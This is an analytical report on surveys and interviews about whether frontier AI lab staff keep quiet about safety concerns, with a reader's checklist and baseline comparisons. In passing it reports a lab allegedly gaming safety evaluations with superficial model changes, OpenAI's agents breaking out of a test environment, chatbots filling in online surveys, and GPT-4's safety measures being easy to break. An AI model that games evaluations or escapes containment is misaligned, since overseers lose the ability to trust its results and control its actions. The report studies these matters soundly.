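A few impostors can noticeably change the results of a small survey. Suppose 90 lab employees respond and 18 of them, or 20%, say that fear kept them quiet. If ten outsiders also respond and all say the same, the figure rises to 28%. AIWI's page mentions no payment, the usual motive for survey fraud, but someone who wants to make the labs look bad or good would still have a reason to fill in the form.

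Researchers disagree about how often chatbots infiltrate online surveys. In 2025 the Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood reported in *PNAS* that AI chatbots could technically do so. A later preprint by Andrew Gordon and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found little sign of it happening. They examined about 4,800 responses collected by 12 survey companies and judged that fewer than 1% contained text probably not written by a human. On a thirteenth service, Amazon Mechanical Turk, their tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses.

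Gordon works for Prolific, the survey recruitment company that funded the study and built the detection tool. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate. He points to Prolific's financial stake in the result and says that outsiders can't verify the claims because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans had. That is a good result, but if the tool's true error rate on human answers were 2%, a trial this small would still produce no false flags about one time in twelve. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so its figure is probably too low for a survey with an open link.

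The answers that the tool flagged were mostly poor, with low scores for consistency and comprehension, so Gordon thinks they came from the simple scripts that have long been a problem in online surveys. When his team gave the survey to three chatbots, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure. This weakens any check that looks for contradictions, such as AIWI's clean-up. It would flag simple scripts and some real engineers who were tired, but a chatbot's consistent answers could pass. Insider questions should work better if the answers have never appeared online.

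Natalia Pinzón of the University of California, Davis, who has studied the integrity of online survey data, thinks the broader problem is human fraud, including coordinated groups and people who use chatbots to write their answers. Retraction Watch adds that people have an incentive to take surveys for which they don't qualify. For a lab survey, that makes confirming employment more urgent than detecting machine-written text. A text detector could also remove real employees who used a chatbot to disguise their writing.

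AIWI could show how much its screening affects its results by publishing the number of responses it removed under each check, and the main percentages with and without those responses. In the example above, readers would see both 28% and 20%, and could judge whether the ten responses should have been removed.

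## What interviews with lab insiders report

Interviewers need such checks less. In an hour's conversation, an interviewer can usually tell whether someone works at a lab, can ask what a vague answer meant, and may hear reasons for silence that survey writers hadn't thought to list. But interviewers can talk to only a few people, whom they tend to find through acquaintances. Gladstone AI, AIWI and Palisade Research have each published accounts from lab insiders. AIWI's work includes an anonymous survey, but it has released mostly quotations and a few percentages, so it is best read alongside the interviews.

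### Gladstone AI's interviews for the State Department

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on the national security risks of advanced AI. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone published excerpts from its private conversations with the lab employees without naming them or their companies.

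The figure of 200 covers all the experts, and Perrigo gives no separate number for lab staff. He also doesn't explain how Gladstone found them or what it asked.

One employee described what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" that came from the lab's wish not to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another feared that their lab could not contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that can do most tasks at least as well as a person, even though the lab expected to build one soon. Gladstone also wrote that many technical staff privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing models. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab believed the lab was gaming safety evaluations by making superficial changes to a model so it would pass tests whose questions the lab already knew.

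Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that many of the people who shared concerns thought going public would probably end their ability to influence key decisions. This is different from fearing for one's salary or equity. An employee who believes she is the most cautious person in her team's launch discussions may keep quiet in public so that she can stay part of them. If a questionnaire offered only fear of punishment and a belief that nothing would change as reasons for silence, she might tick "fear", and the surveyor would then count a tactical decision as a chilling effect.

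Harris was summarising what people had told him, and his "many" refers only to those who had brought concerns to Gladstone. He called the company "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations would avoid a catastrophe. Employees who were content with their lab had little reason to contact it. Harris also said that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most worried. That may be true, but Gladstone would have got the same impression if worried people had simply been more willing to talk.

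The anonymity makes Gladstone's claims hard to check, because any of the four companies could say that a complaint was about another. None of them responded immediately when Perrigo asked for comment. The worry about containment has gained some support since then, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, although nobody outside Gladstone knows whether the employee who raised it worked at OpenAI. The interviews also took place before the mid-2024 dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, when many lab employees may have first learned how much leaving on bad terms could cost them.

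### The 2025 survey and interviews by AIWI

AIWI asked about whistleblowing directly. It began its research in early 2024, mostly by talking to people outside the labs. In August 2025, Koch said he had talked to 170 governance researchers and "some insiders", correcting Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who had said he talked to a hundred insiders.

AIWI then ran an anonymous survey. Koch said it made a separate link for each AI company and shared the links through its network and directly with individuals, without collecting names. Later it added a public call for responses, which was still open that August. Koch's figures don't distinguish responses through the private links from responses to the public call.

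| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their company says it has a whistleblowing policy, but they did not know of it or where to find it | 55% |
| Could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers | Over 90% |
| Had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concern or act on it | 100% |
| Wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies | 100% |

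Koch also said that the vast majority had received no training on the policies. He did not say how many people answered, but if he rounded in the usual way, at least 11 answered the question about policies, because no smaller group can produce 55% (6 of 11 is 54.5%). Eleven respondents would also fit the other figures, since 10 of 11 is 91%, but so would 200. Koch mentioned a "limited sample size" when he described a difference between junior and senior staff, which suggests that the true number is closer to 11.

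Details of the survey have been slow to appear. In June 2025 Wilson, Koch and three colleagues quoted three respondents and wrote that AIWI would release a full analysis "in the coming months". In July, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German non-profit that hosts AIWI, announced the campaign for published policies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, carried the same survey quotations in August 2025 and June 2026, with no sample size or full results at either date. AIWI has since opened its new survey with Coventry University.

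Koch also said on the podcast that several of the quotations were "rephrased", including one in which an employee expected official channels to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Wilson and colleagues print that sentence in quotation marks and attribute it to an "AI employee", without mentioning the rewording. Rewording protects respondents, but a single word such as "subtle" may be AIWI's and shouldn't be given much weight.

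AIWI's publications give two different origins for the same sentence. Wilson and colleagues credit it to the anonymous survey, as does the campaign's main page, but AIWI's launch post for the campaign quotes it as an insider's remark in a passage about interviews. One person may have given the answer in both settings, or AIWI may have used "interviews" loosely for all its contacts with insiders. Until AIWI explains, it is safer to treat the survey and interview quotations as one body of evidence, because counting them separately could count the same person twice.

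Despite these faults, the material explains some things that percentages can't. Fear may be part of the reason that 55% of respondents didn't know about their company's policy. One respondent said that it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If that is accurate, an employee can't take the training to learn how to complain about her manager without her manager finding out. An all-staff email explaining the policy would do little about employees' fear of asking.

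AIWI also reports that insiders suspect an official report would achieve nothing or might even be a trap. Koch described how an employee could get into trouble without anyone thinking of her actions as whistleblowing. She raises a concern with her manager, who doesn't share it, so she goes one level up. The manager resents this, and the employee's next performance review is poor. When Labenz asked for evidence of retaliation at AI companies, Koch said there was very little data, and he relied on well-known cases and on what support organisations tell AIWI. Insiders' expectation of subtle punishment is thus well documented, but almost nobody has measured how often such punishment happens.

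The respondent who thought that confidentiality agreements ruled out going to the government was partly wrong, at least under US law. According to Wilson and colleagues, a securities rule forbids companies from stopping people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects some confidential disclosures to officials. Both apply to breaches of the law, so an employee worried about a model that was dangerous but legal might be right to think the agreements still bound her. An OpenAI employee would also have had reason to believe that the company saw it that way, since in July 2024 employees filed a complaint alleging that it required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it does not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement, but Wilson and colleagues doubt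 that this amounts to a promise not to punish employees who make them. A mistaken belief about a contract keeps people quiet as effectively as a correct one, but a company could easily correct it by telling staff in writing what they may report and to whom.

Doubt about their own judgement may deter senior staff from speaking up more than it deters junior staff. Koch said a fairly senior person in a safety role rated being unable to assess a risk's severity as an extremely high barrier, while junior staff often rated it lower. He wondered whether this was because juniors work on more concrete problems, but said the difference could be chance.

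He said many of the people AIWI talked to still thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would fix a glaring problem internally. They distrusted the companies on less clear-cut problems, where reasonable colleagues disagree about whether anything is wrong. This makes any single figure on trust harder to interpret, because an employee could trust leadership to act on an obvious danger but not on an ambiguous one.

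### Palisade Research's filmed interviews

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published filmed interviews in September 2026 with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Viewers can see who is speaking, which confirms that the interviewees are insiders but leaves them without the protection of anonymity.

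The interviews were about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, rather than retaliation. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. The interviews are still relevant to willingness to speak, because they show current employees saying alarming things in public.

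They also show how some of those employees justify staying. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks. Harris described similar reasoning two years earlier, when Gladstone's interviewees worried about losing their influence. Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both Nanda and Ladish wanted to reduce the same danger, so a researcher could not tell how worried either man was from whether he stayed.

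Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* also includes a warning from Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind that viewers should certainly distrust what she said because the lab paid her. The same concern applies to every current employee interviewed on camera. Anonymous respondents can exaggerate without being identified, but named employees have to consider how an interview will look to their employer. If anonymous answers and named interviews disagreed about how safe it is to speak, the anonymous answers would probably be closer to what people privately think.

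Palisade's video interviews are evidence only about whether lab staff can safely give general warnings about AI. By the time the videos appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower AI development and Sam Altman had agreed with him, so such warnings were no longer much of a dissent. An employee who disclosed confidential information about her employer, for example that her team skipped a test last month, could expect a very different response from one who criticised the industry by saying that AI might kill everyone.

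SMARTmania reports that, in the project's FAQ, Palisade says it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also says there that it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic shortly before the series. The only interviewee from Anthropic is Ladish, who founded Palisade, so the series has no independent interviewee from that company.

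Palisade recorded 22 interviews and has released 12 so far. The other ten may be waiting to be edited, but if any interviewees asked Palisade to withhold their recordings because they feared their employers, the published set would leave out the people who matter most for measuring fear. Palisade could settle this by publishing how many people withdrew and, in general terms, why.

Choosing extinction as the subject narrows the group further. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* discusses David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026 over the company's safety culture. In Zvi's account, Robinson is not especially worried about extinction and complains about more mundane failures. An insider like him could report a great deal about how a lab handles safety, but he is an unlikely guest for a series about the end of humanity.

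The twelve interviews are a poor guide to what most AI researchers think, as larger surveys show. SMARTmania compares them with a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered a question about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median of 10% and an average of 18%. Irving's estimate is far above both, while Nanda's minimum matches the median. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached took part, so its results could be skewed too.

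Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, which asked researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, and the share was about the same in universities and in industry. The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation as their main worry. Watching only Palisade's videos could give someone the mistaken impression that most researchers worry chiefly about extinction.

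### What interviews can establish

One truthful interview is enough to show that a belief exists, so a single employee who thought otherwise would refute a lab's claim that all its staff knew they could go to a regulator. To the extent that the interviewees were genuine, AIWI's and Gladstone's material shows that some insiders expect quiet punishment, some think their contracts forbid going to the government, and some keep silent in public to preserve their influence. It doesn't show whether these people are 5% of lab staff or 60%.

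How much an unrepresentative sample matters depends on the claim. Gladstone's source who believed that a lab was gaming its evaluations was making a claim about the lab. If the source was honest and had direct knowledge, the claim could be right even if every colleague was unaware or unconcerned. The claim that staff are afraid to speak is about the staff as a whole, so its reliability depends heavily on who was left out. Campaigners and journalists often present the two kinds of claim together, and a reader who dismisses both as unrepresentative will miss some useful warnings.

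Interviews can also show how someone gets from a worry to a decision. Labenz, who hosts the podcast and has given AIWI money and volunteer time, described his own case there. In late 2022 he was an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release. He found the version with safety measures trivially easy to break, and his contacts at OpenAI would not answer his questions. He did not know which regulator would understand the problem. He considered going to the press, but feared that publicity would attract more investment and speed the technology up. He talked to friends in AI safety, and at the suggestion of one of them he went to OpenAI's board. OpenAI soon removed him from the testing programme, saying that he had discussed the matter with outsiders.

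A tick-box survey would have recorded that Labenz raised a concern internally and suffered for it. It would have missed his worry that going public might do harm, a reason for silence unrelated to fear for oneself. The outcome would also have been hard to classify, since Labenz calls it "an interesting question" whether his removal was retaliation. This is one man's recollection, more than two years later, and OpenAI might describe the events differently.

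Interviews with a small number of randomly chosen employees can uncover most of the common reasons for silence. Suppose that 20% of a lab's staff keep quiet for a certain reason (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of twelve randomly chosen people has that reason is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%. For a reason that only 5% of staff share, the chance falls to 46%. If the interviewer instead talks only to friends on safety teams, a reason that is common among product engineers or sales staff might never come up, however many friends they interview.

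Similar answers from separate projects strengthen each other only if the projects reached different people, and there are signs that these projects draw on the same circle. Daniel Kokotajlo appears in Palisade's series and has signed AIWI's campaign, and AIWI developed its advice service for insiders with a former OpenAI whistleblower. Because Gladstone's interviewees are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether some of them later talked to AIWI too.

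*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about AI safety, lists its own limits. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and the framing of the questions probably influenced the answers. One to four months usually passed between the interview and the write-up, and in one case a year, so people may have changed their minds. Such delays could matter even more for questions about retaliation. An OpenAI employee who felt free to talk in summer 2026 might well have refused by autumn, after Palisade released its videos in September and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October.

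The most practical use of these interviews is to write better survey questions. Researchers surveying lab staff could add three answers to their list of reasons for keeping quiet: wanting to keep influence over decisions, fearing that publicity would make the problem worse, and not wanting to be noticed asking how to report. They could also ask separately about obvious and ambiguous dangers. With enough respondents, they could then measure how common each reason is.

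## What polls of AI workers report

One agency claims to have measured how many people who build AI, a wider group than frontier lab staff, have kept quiet out of fear. Mousicos reported its results on the technology site Tech.co on 26 October 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. No other poll found so far gives percentages for this, so campaigners and journalists are likely to cite this one in arguments about the labs.

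### The Movchan Agency survey

| What respondents told Movchan Agency | Share |
|---|---|
| Had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky | 82% |
| Had done so more than once | 54% |
| Stayed quiet for fear of being blacklisted in the industry | 42% |
| Stayed quiet for fear of losing equity or vesting (the schedule on which promised shares become theirs) | 40% |
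| Would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability | 72% |
| Thought their company's claims about AI were overstated | Nearly 1 in 4 |

Movchan's own post about the survey would not open in early December 2026, which leaves several basic facts unknown, including what the agency sells. Companies often publish surveys to attract press coverage, and the results they want depend on their business. Many of Movchan's respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position, which would suit a recruiter seeking candidates or a public relations firm seeking clients. Movchan may be neither, so there is no basis for guessing which way its interests might have biased the figures.

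The number of respondents is also unknown and can't be worked out from the percentages. If all five exact figures are shares of the same group, that group could be 50 people (41, 27, 21, 20 and 36 of them) or 5,000. In a group of 50, the gap between the 42% who feared blacklisting and the 40% who feared losing equity would be one person.

It is also not known how Movchan found its respondents, whether it checked where they worked, or whether any of them worked at a frontier lab. Mousicos calls them "AI workers" and says they work directly on the technology, which could describe a researcher at Anthropic or a programmer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website. If a million people worldwide fit that description (an invented figure), the roughly 10,000 lab staff assumed earlier would be 1% of them, and a random sample of 500 would include about five. The answers about equity suggest that many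 respondents own or expect shares in their employer, but so do people at many start-ups that have never trained a large model.

More is known about the question's wording than about the sample, though only from Mousicos's paraphrase. The question covered concerns about safety, capability and accuracy, but her headline, "Study: 82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety", and the link to Movchan's post mention only safety. "Capability" is also ambiguous, because a respondent might have worried that a model could do too much or too little. Unless Movchan recorded which kind of concern each person had, the share who kept quiet about safety could be anything from zero to 82%.

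Workers can also raise concerns outside meetings. Someone who kept quiet in a meeting but wrote to her manager that afternoon could truthfully answer yes, even though she had raised her concern. The question as Mousicos gives it has no time limit, so someone with ten years in the industry has had far more chances to stay quiet than someone hired last spring.

Movchan's question also specified risk as the reason for silence, so people who kept quiet because they thought nothing would change should have answered no. The follow-up about reasons could then do little more than separate kinds of fear, and it can't show whether more people stay silent out of fear or out of a sense of futility.

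The denominators are also unclear. If Movchan put the question to everyone, at least 82% of respondents would have had a concern that felt risky to raise. If the question counted only people who had ever had a concern, the share of all respondents who kept quiet would be smaller. For example, if 100 of 200 respondents had a concern and 82 of those kept quiet, the share would be 41%.

It is also unclear whether the percentages for each reason are shares of all respondents or only of those who had stayed silent. Mousicos introduces the reasons as answers to why people had stayed silent, which suggests shares of the silent group. In that case, the 42% who feared blacklisting would be about 34% of all respondents. However, the 42% and 40% add up to exactly 82%, the share of respondents who had stayed silent. This may be coincidence, but it would also happen if both were shares of all respondents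 and every silent person chose one of those two fears. Blacklisting would then account for about half of the silent group.

If the respondents were genuine, the survey shows that some people who work on AI have kept quiet in meetings because speaking felt risky, and that some of them feared for their equity or their next job. It gives no usable estimate of how common this is at OpenAI or any other frontier lab.

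### Polls on nearby subjects

A handful of searches in early December 2026 found no press survey of AI lab employees about fear of speaking up, and no poll by the workplace app Blind that asked staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta about it. Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon* and The Free Press Journal's *72% Of Indian Tech Workers Want To Quit Industry* (2026) report Blind polls that asked tech workers in India about their jobs. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (in Romanian) describes a poll of AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, of people who use AI at work.

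| Who ran it | Date | Respondents | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | July 2026 | 1,552 professionals in India | 66% of those in AI and machine learning expected layoffs or a significant cut in their team within three to six months |
| Blind | 6–19 November 2026 | 2,958 professionals in India | 72% would switch to a completely different career |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research | Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed |
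| Writer | Probably published April 2026 | Probably 2,400 office workers | Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation |

Only Writer's survey asked about retaliation, but its respondents were reporting on AI tools they use rather than models they build. Complaining that a supplier's chatbot is biased is presumably less risky for an employee than criticising her employer's own product. The date and size in the table come from Fortune (2026), which describes what is probably the same survey, by Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Half of those 2,400 people were senior executives. If HRreview's "employees" are the other 1,200, three in ten is about 360 people.

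HRreview also reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. That is slightly below the share who were afraid to report, so if both are shares of all employees, some of those who were afraid had probably not seen such output. The share of witnesses who were afraid would be the most useful figure to compare with a lab, but it can't be calculated from these two percentages.

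Blind could run the missing poll of lab staff because it checks work email addresses. The answers would need to be reported by company. In Blind's July results, the share who felt their jobs were at risk varied more between companies, from 9% at the software company Zoho to 81% at Salesforce, than between types of work, from 51% in data and analytics to 68% in sales and marketing. Some of the variation between companies may be chance, since Blind publishes a company's figure once it has ten responses, when each response counts for ten percentage points. Even so, if fear of speaking up varies between employers in a similar way, a single percentage for "AI workers" might not describe any lab.

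Fear of layoffs may also discourage people from raising concerns. An employee who expects layoffs on her team has a reason to avoid annoying whoever will choose who goes, and if she is laid off in a group, she will struggle to show that her complaint was the cause. But the 66% figure comes from AI and machine learning staff in India, many of whom probably work for companies that don't train frontier models, and Blind didn't ask them about safety.

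The Free Press Journal's headline about Blind's November poll exaggerates the result, much as the headlines about Movchan's did. It says that 72% of Indian tech workers "want to quit", but Blind asked whether they would change careers if it cost nothing and needed no retraining. Of all respondents, 42% said they would do so only if their pay stayed the same, and 30% said they would leave "in a heartbeat". The Free Press Journal adds that Blind's respondents skew towards its own users, who tend to work at large companies.

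Cybernews published enough detail for readers to check its work. Playtech gives the results to one decimal place along with the sample size, so readers can work out how many people gave each answer. The 22.3% who thought artificial general intelligence already exists are 23 of the 103 respondents. The 30.4% who found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years must be 31 of 102, so one person apparently skipped that question. Readers can't do this with Movchan's rounded percentages.

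Two articles that probably describe the same Cybernews poll report different figures. Playtech leads with the almost 40% of researchers who wanted AI development slowed, while Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. If they do describe the same poll, both figures can be right, and more than a tenth of the researchers wanted development stopped.

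That is far from the 72% in Movchan's survey who would support a pause, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Cybernews seems to have had respondents choose between several options, while Movchan, in Mousicos's account, asked whether they would support one particular proposal. A researcher who would prefer to slow down might still sign a memorandum for a pause if that were the only option offered. The respondents also differ, because Cybernews required a record of published research, which excludes lab engineers who have never published.

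### What the labs publish

The searches also turned up no lab-published staff survey on speaking up. Labs may well run such surveys and keep the results private, as Meta did with its employee satisfaction scores until reporters saw them.

AI labs do publish surveys of people outside their companies. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released results from a late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear, at 64%. Anthropic could presumably survey its own staff too.

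Labs have mostly disclosed their policies on raising concerns. OpenAI says that its published policy protects employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. In a 2025 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies covered credible safety concerns that break no specific rule, including the risk of losing control of an AI system, and whether they protected people who report in good faith without being certain. An engineer worried about a legal but dangerous release would need both protections. The Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again includes a survey, which companies answer rather than their staff.

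### A checklist for reading a headline about silent AI workers

1. Find the question and compare it with the headline. Put back whatever the headline writer dropped, such as other kinds of concern or a condition like "if it cost nothing".
2. Check who the "AI workers" are. People who build AI, people who use it in an office and people who have published research on it are different groups, and a poll of any of them may include nobody from a frontier lab.
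3. Find out how many people answered that particular question, then turn the percentage into a number of people. If the pollster gives no number, don't repeat the percentage as an estimate of anything.
4. Look for how the pollster found respondents and confirmed where they worked. An open link and a work-email check can produce very different samples under the same label.
5. Identify the denominator. It could be everyone, people who had a concern, or people who had a concern and kept quiet.
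6. Check what counted as silence. Saying nothing in one meeting is much less serious than never telling anyone, and "ever" covers more than "in the past year".
7. See who paid for the poll and what they sell. A commercial interest is a reason to read the question more closely, but it doesn't make the answers false.
8. Rewrite the headline with the answers included. For Movchan's survey, that gives: "82% of an unknown number of people described as AI workers say they have at some point kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt risky."

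## How other workers answer similar questions

Rewriting Movchan's headline that way makes it accurate, but readers still can't tell whether AI workers are quieter than anyone else without a figure for a comparison group, such as other tech workers or employees in general. If a third of lab staff and a third of all American employees would keep quiet out of fear, the labs have the same problem as other workplaces, and the usual remedies might help. If the lab figure were twice as high, something about the labs would need explaining.

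Five surveys come closest to supplying a baseline. Stack Overflow (2018), a question-and-answer site for programmers, added ethics questions to its annual developer survey in January 2018, and Computer Weekly's *What would coders do in ethical grey areas?* gives the results. Miller and Coldicutt's *People, Power and Technology* (2019) reports what UK tech workers told the think tank Doteveryone. *Corporate integrity standards on the up but headwinds remain strong* (2024) covers a survey of large organisations around the world by the accounting and consulting firm EY. *Trust @Work* (2026) covers employed Americans and comes from Outten & Golden, a firm that represents employees in disputes with their employers. *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the software company Writer's survey of office workers, which HRreview reported.

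| Who answered | When | Number | Question | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers in 183 countries | January 2018 | Over 100,000 took the survey | Would you report an ethical problem with code? | Depends on the problem 46.5%; only inside the organisation 35.7%; publicly just over 13%; no 4.6% | Stack Overflow |
| UK tech workers | February to March 2019 | 1,010, of whom 287 had seen a potentially harmful decision | What did you do about it? (asked of the 287) | Told a manager or HR 47%; left the company 18%; did nothing 10% | Two UK government bodies and Omidyar Network, through Doteveryone |
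| Board members, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories | October 2023 to January 2024 | 5,464 in all | Did you face pressure not to use the whistleblowing hotline? (hotline users only) | Yes 54% | EY |
| Employed US adults | November 2025 | 1,051 | Do you feel comfortable voicing concerns or dissent without fear of retaliation? | Yes 73%; no 10%; couldn't say 17% | Outten & Golden |
| The same US adults | November 2025 | 1,051 | Would fear of negative consequences prevent you from reporting issues at work? | Yes 33% | Outten & Golden |
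| Non-technical employees who use AI at work, in five countries | December 2025 to January 2026 | Probably 1,200 | Do you feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally? | No, for fear of retaliation: 30% | Writer |

The table paraphrases the questions. The unfavourable answers range from 5% to 54%, mostly because the questions differ.

### Tech workers in 2018 and 2019

Stack Overflow ran its survey nearly five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are dated. Only 4.6% of developers said they would not report an ethical problem with code, but almost half said it would depend on the problem. The share who would report could therefore be anywhere from about 49%, if none of that group would, to about 95%, if all of them would. The question was also hypothetical, and Oelrich's comparison of hypothetical and real cases suggests that people overestimate how readily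 they will report.

The split between internal and public reporting is more useful to someone surveying lab employees. Of the developers who firmly said they would report a problem, just over a quarter were willing to go public. Computer Weekly also reports that just under 20% thought they would be responsible if someone used their code unethically, while 57.5% held upper management responsible. Developers who hold management responsible may stay silent about a bad decision even if they aren't afraid to speak up.

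In a survey for Doteveryone, the polling company Ipsos MORI asked tech workers whether they had experienced decisions about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society, and 28% had. Of those, 51% had told colleagues, 47% had told a manager or human resources, and 29% had gone to an external body. People could give several answers.

Doteveryone's finding that 10% did nothing and Movchan's finding that 82% of respondents had kept quiet in a meeting could both be true of the same workforce, because people who keep quiet in a meeting may raise the matter elsewhere. The gap between the figures therefore does not establish that silence has risen sharply since 2019. Doteveryone's figure is also higher under a stricter definition of speaking up, since 53% of those who had seen a worrying decision did not take it to a manager or HR, although some of them went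 to an outside body. That is close to Oelrich's finding that about 58% of employees who had suspected an economic crime had not reported it.

Doteveryone's was the only survey in the table with separate figures for people who worked in AI. Among AI workers, 59% had experienced a potentially harmful decision, compared with 28% of all tech workers. Of those who had, 27% of AI workers and 18% of all tech workers left the company as a result. AI workers who reported a concern to their employer or an outside body were also more likely to say the matter ended satisfactorily (93%, compared with 79% of all tech workers who reported one).

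These results are hard to reconcile. If only 7% of the AI workers who reported a concern were dissatisfied, most of those who left must have gone without reporting anything, left even though the problem was resolved, or been thinking of a different occasion. The AI group may also have been small. Only 53 people in the whole survey had left a job over such a decision, so the 27% represents at most 53 people and probably far fewer.

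Miller and Coldicutt quote respondents who worried about addictive features and job losses from automation as well as poor testing, so the 59% covers much more than what a frontier lab would call safety. In early 2019, "AI" also included a lot of ordinary software. The report has no figure on fear of reprisal, so it can serve as a baseline only for what people did.

### Interviews with engineers and AI ethics staff

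Two interview studies from 2023 help explain why tech workers outside the frontier labs keep quiet. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were to work on. They collected 115 survey responses in mid-2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

The engineers feared many of the same harms as lab staff. One engineer's manager threatened to fire him after he objected to a feature that would have wrongly denied people insurance by rounding off the location of their homes. A director in the aid sector told another interviewee that he could not be fired because of a contract, but that the sector was small and his career in it was more or less finished. That warning would be at least as serious at frontier labs, which also form a small field. Another engineer said that Indian colleagues on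 US work visas often have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever they can get.

Engineers found it easier to act if they had savings or no dependants, and harder if they had families to support. A well-paid lab researcher could have enough savings to live without a salary for years, but also unvested equity that she would lose by leaving.

Some workers stayed silent for reasons that had little to do with punishment. A few respondents found it harder to object because their boss was friendly, and one interviewee found it easier once remote work had loosened his ties with his manager. A lab survey that asked only about retaliation would miss people who keep quiet to avoid upsetting someone they like.

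Widder and colleagues also sort concerns by how much of the business they call into question: a bug, a feature, a whole product, or the company's reason for existing. When an engineer reported a possible error affecting the safety of construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because it amounted to asking the founders to close the business.

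Concerns at AI labs, like those at other companies, range from specific faults to objections to the employer's whole business. A researcher who finds a fault in a safety test is reporting a bug, while one who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is in much the same position as an engineer at a payday lender who objects to payday lending. A surveyor who compares labs with other companies therefore has to match the scale of the concern as well as the wording of the question. Otherwise, lab staff might look more silenced than other workers simply because more of them object to their employer's purpose.

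Widder and colleagues recruited partly through message boards and channels devoted to software ethics and deliberately sought people who had concerns. They warn that their results can't show how common any concern is.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies, in jobs closer to those of lab safety staff. Product teams usually welcomed their advice but prioritised launches, and the benefits of ethics measures were hard to show with metrics. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that interviewees relied on. As a result, individuals took on considerable personal risk when they objected, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

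Reorganisations also make retaliation hard to recognise. If a company breaks up a team a month after its members object to a launch, they may never find out whether the objection was the reason. Members of the same team will then give a surveyor different answers about whether they suffered retaliation.

The researchers struggled to find interviewees, which is evidence of caution. They contacted over 150 professionals, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four of the 25 who took part refused to be recorded because the subject was sensitive and they saw a risk to their position. Lab employees who decline surveys today for these reasons are acting much as AI ethics staff at big technology companies did several years ago.

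### Employees in general

Outten & Golden's survey includes the question closest to what a lab surveyor would ask, which is whether people feel comfortable voicing concerns or dissenting opinions without fear of retaliation. 73% said yes, but 33% said that fear would prevent them from reporting issues. Either figure quoted alone could give a one-sided national picture. The shares total 106%, so at least 6% of respondents, or about 63 people, gave both answers. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because respondents may have taken "voicing concerns" to mean disagreeing in a meeting and "reporting" to mean making a formal complaint.

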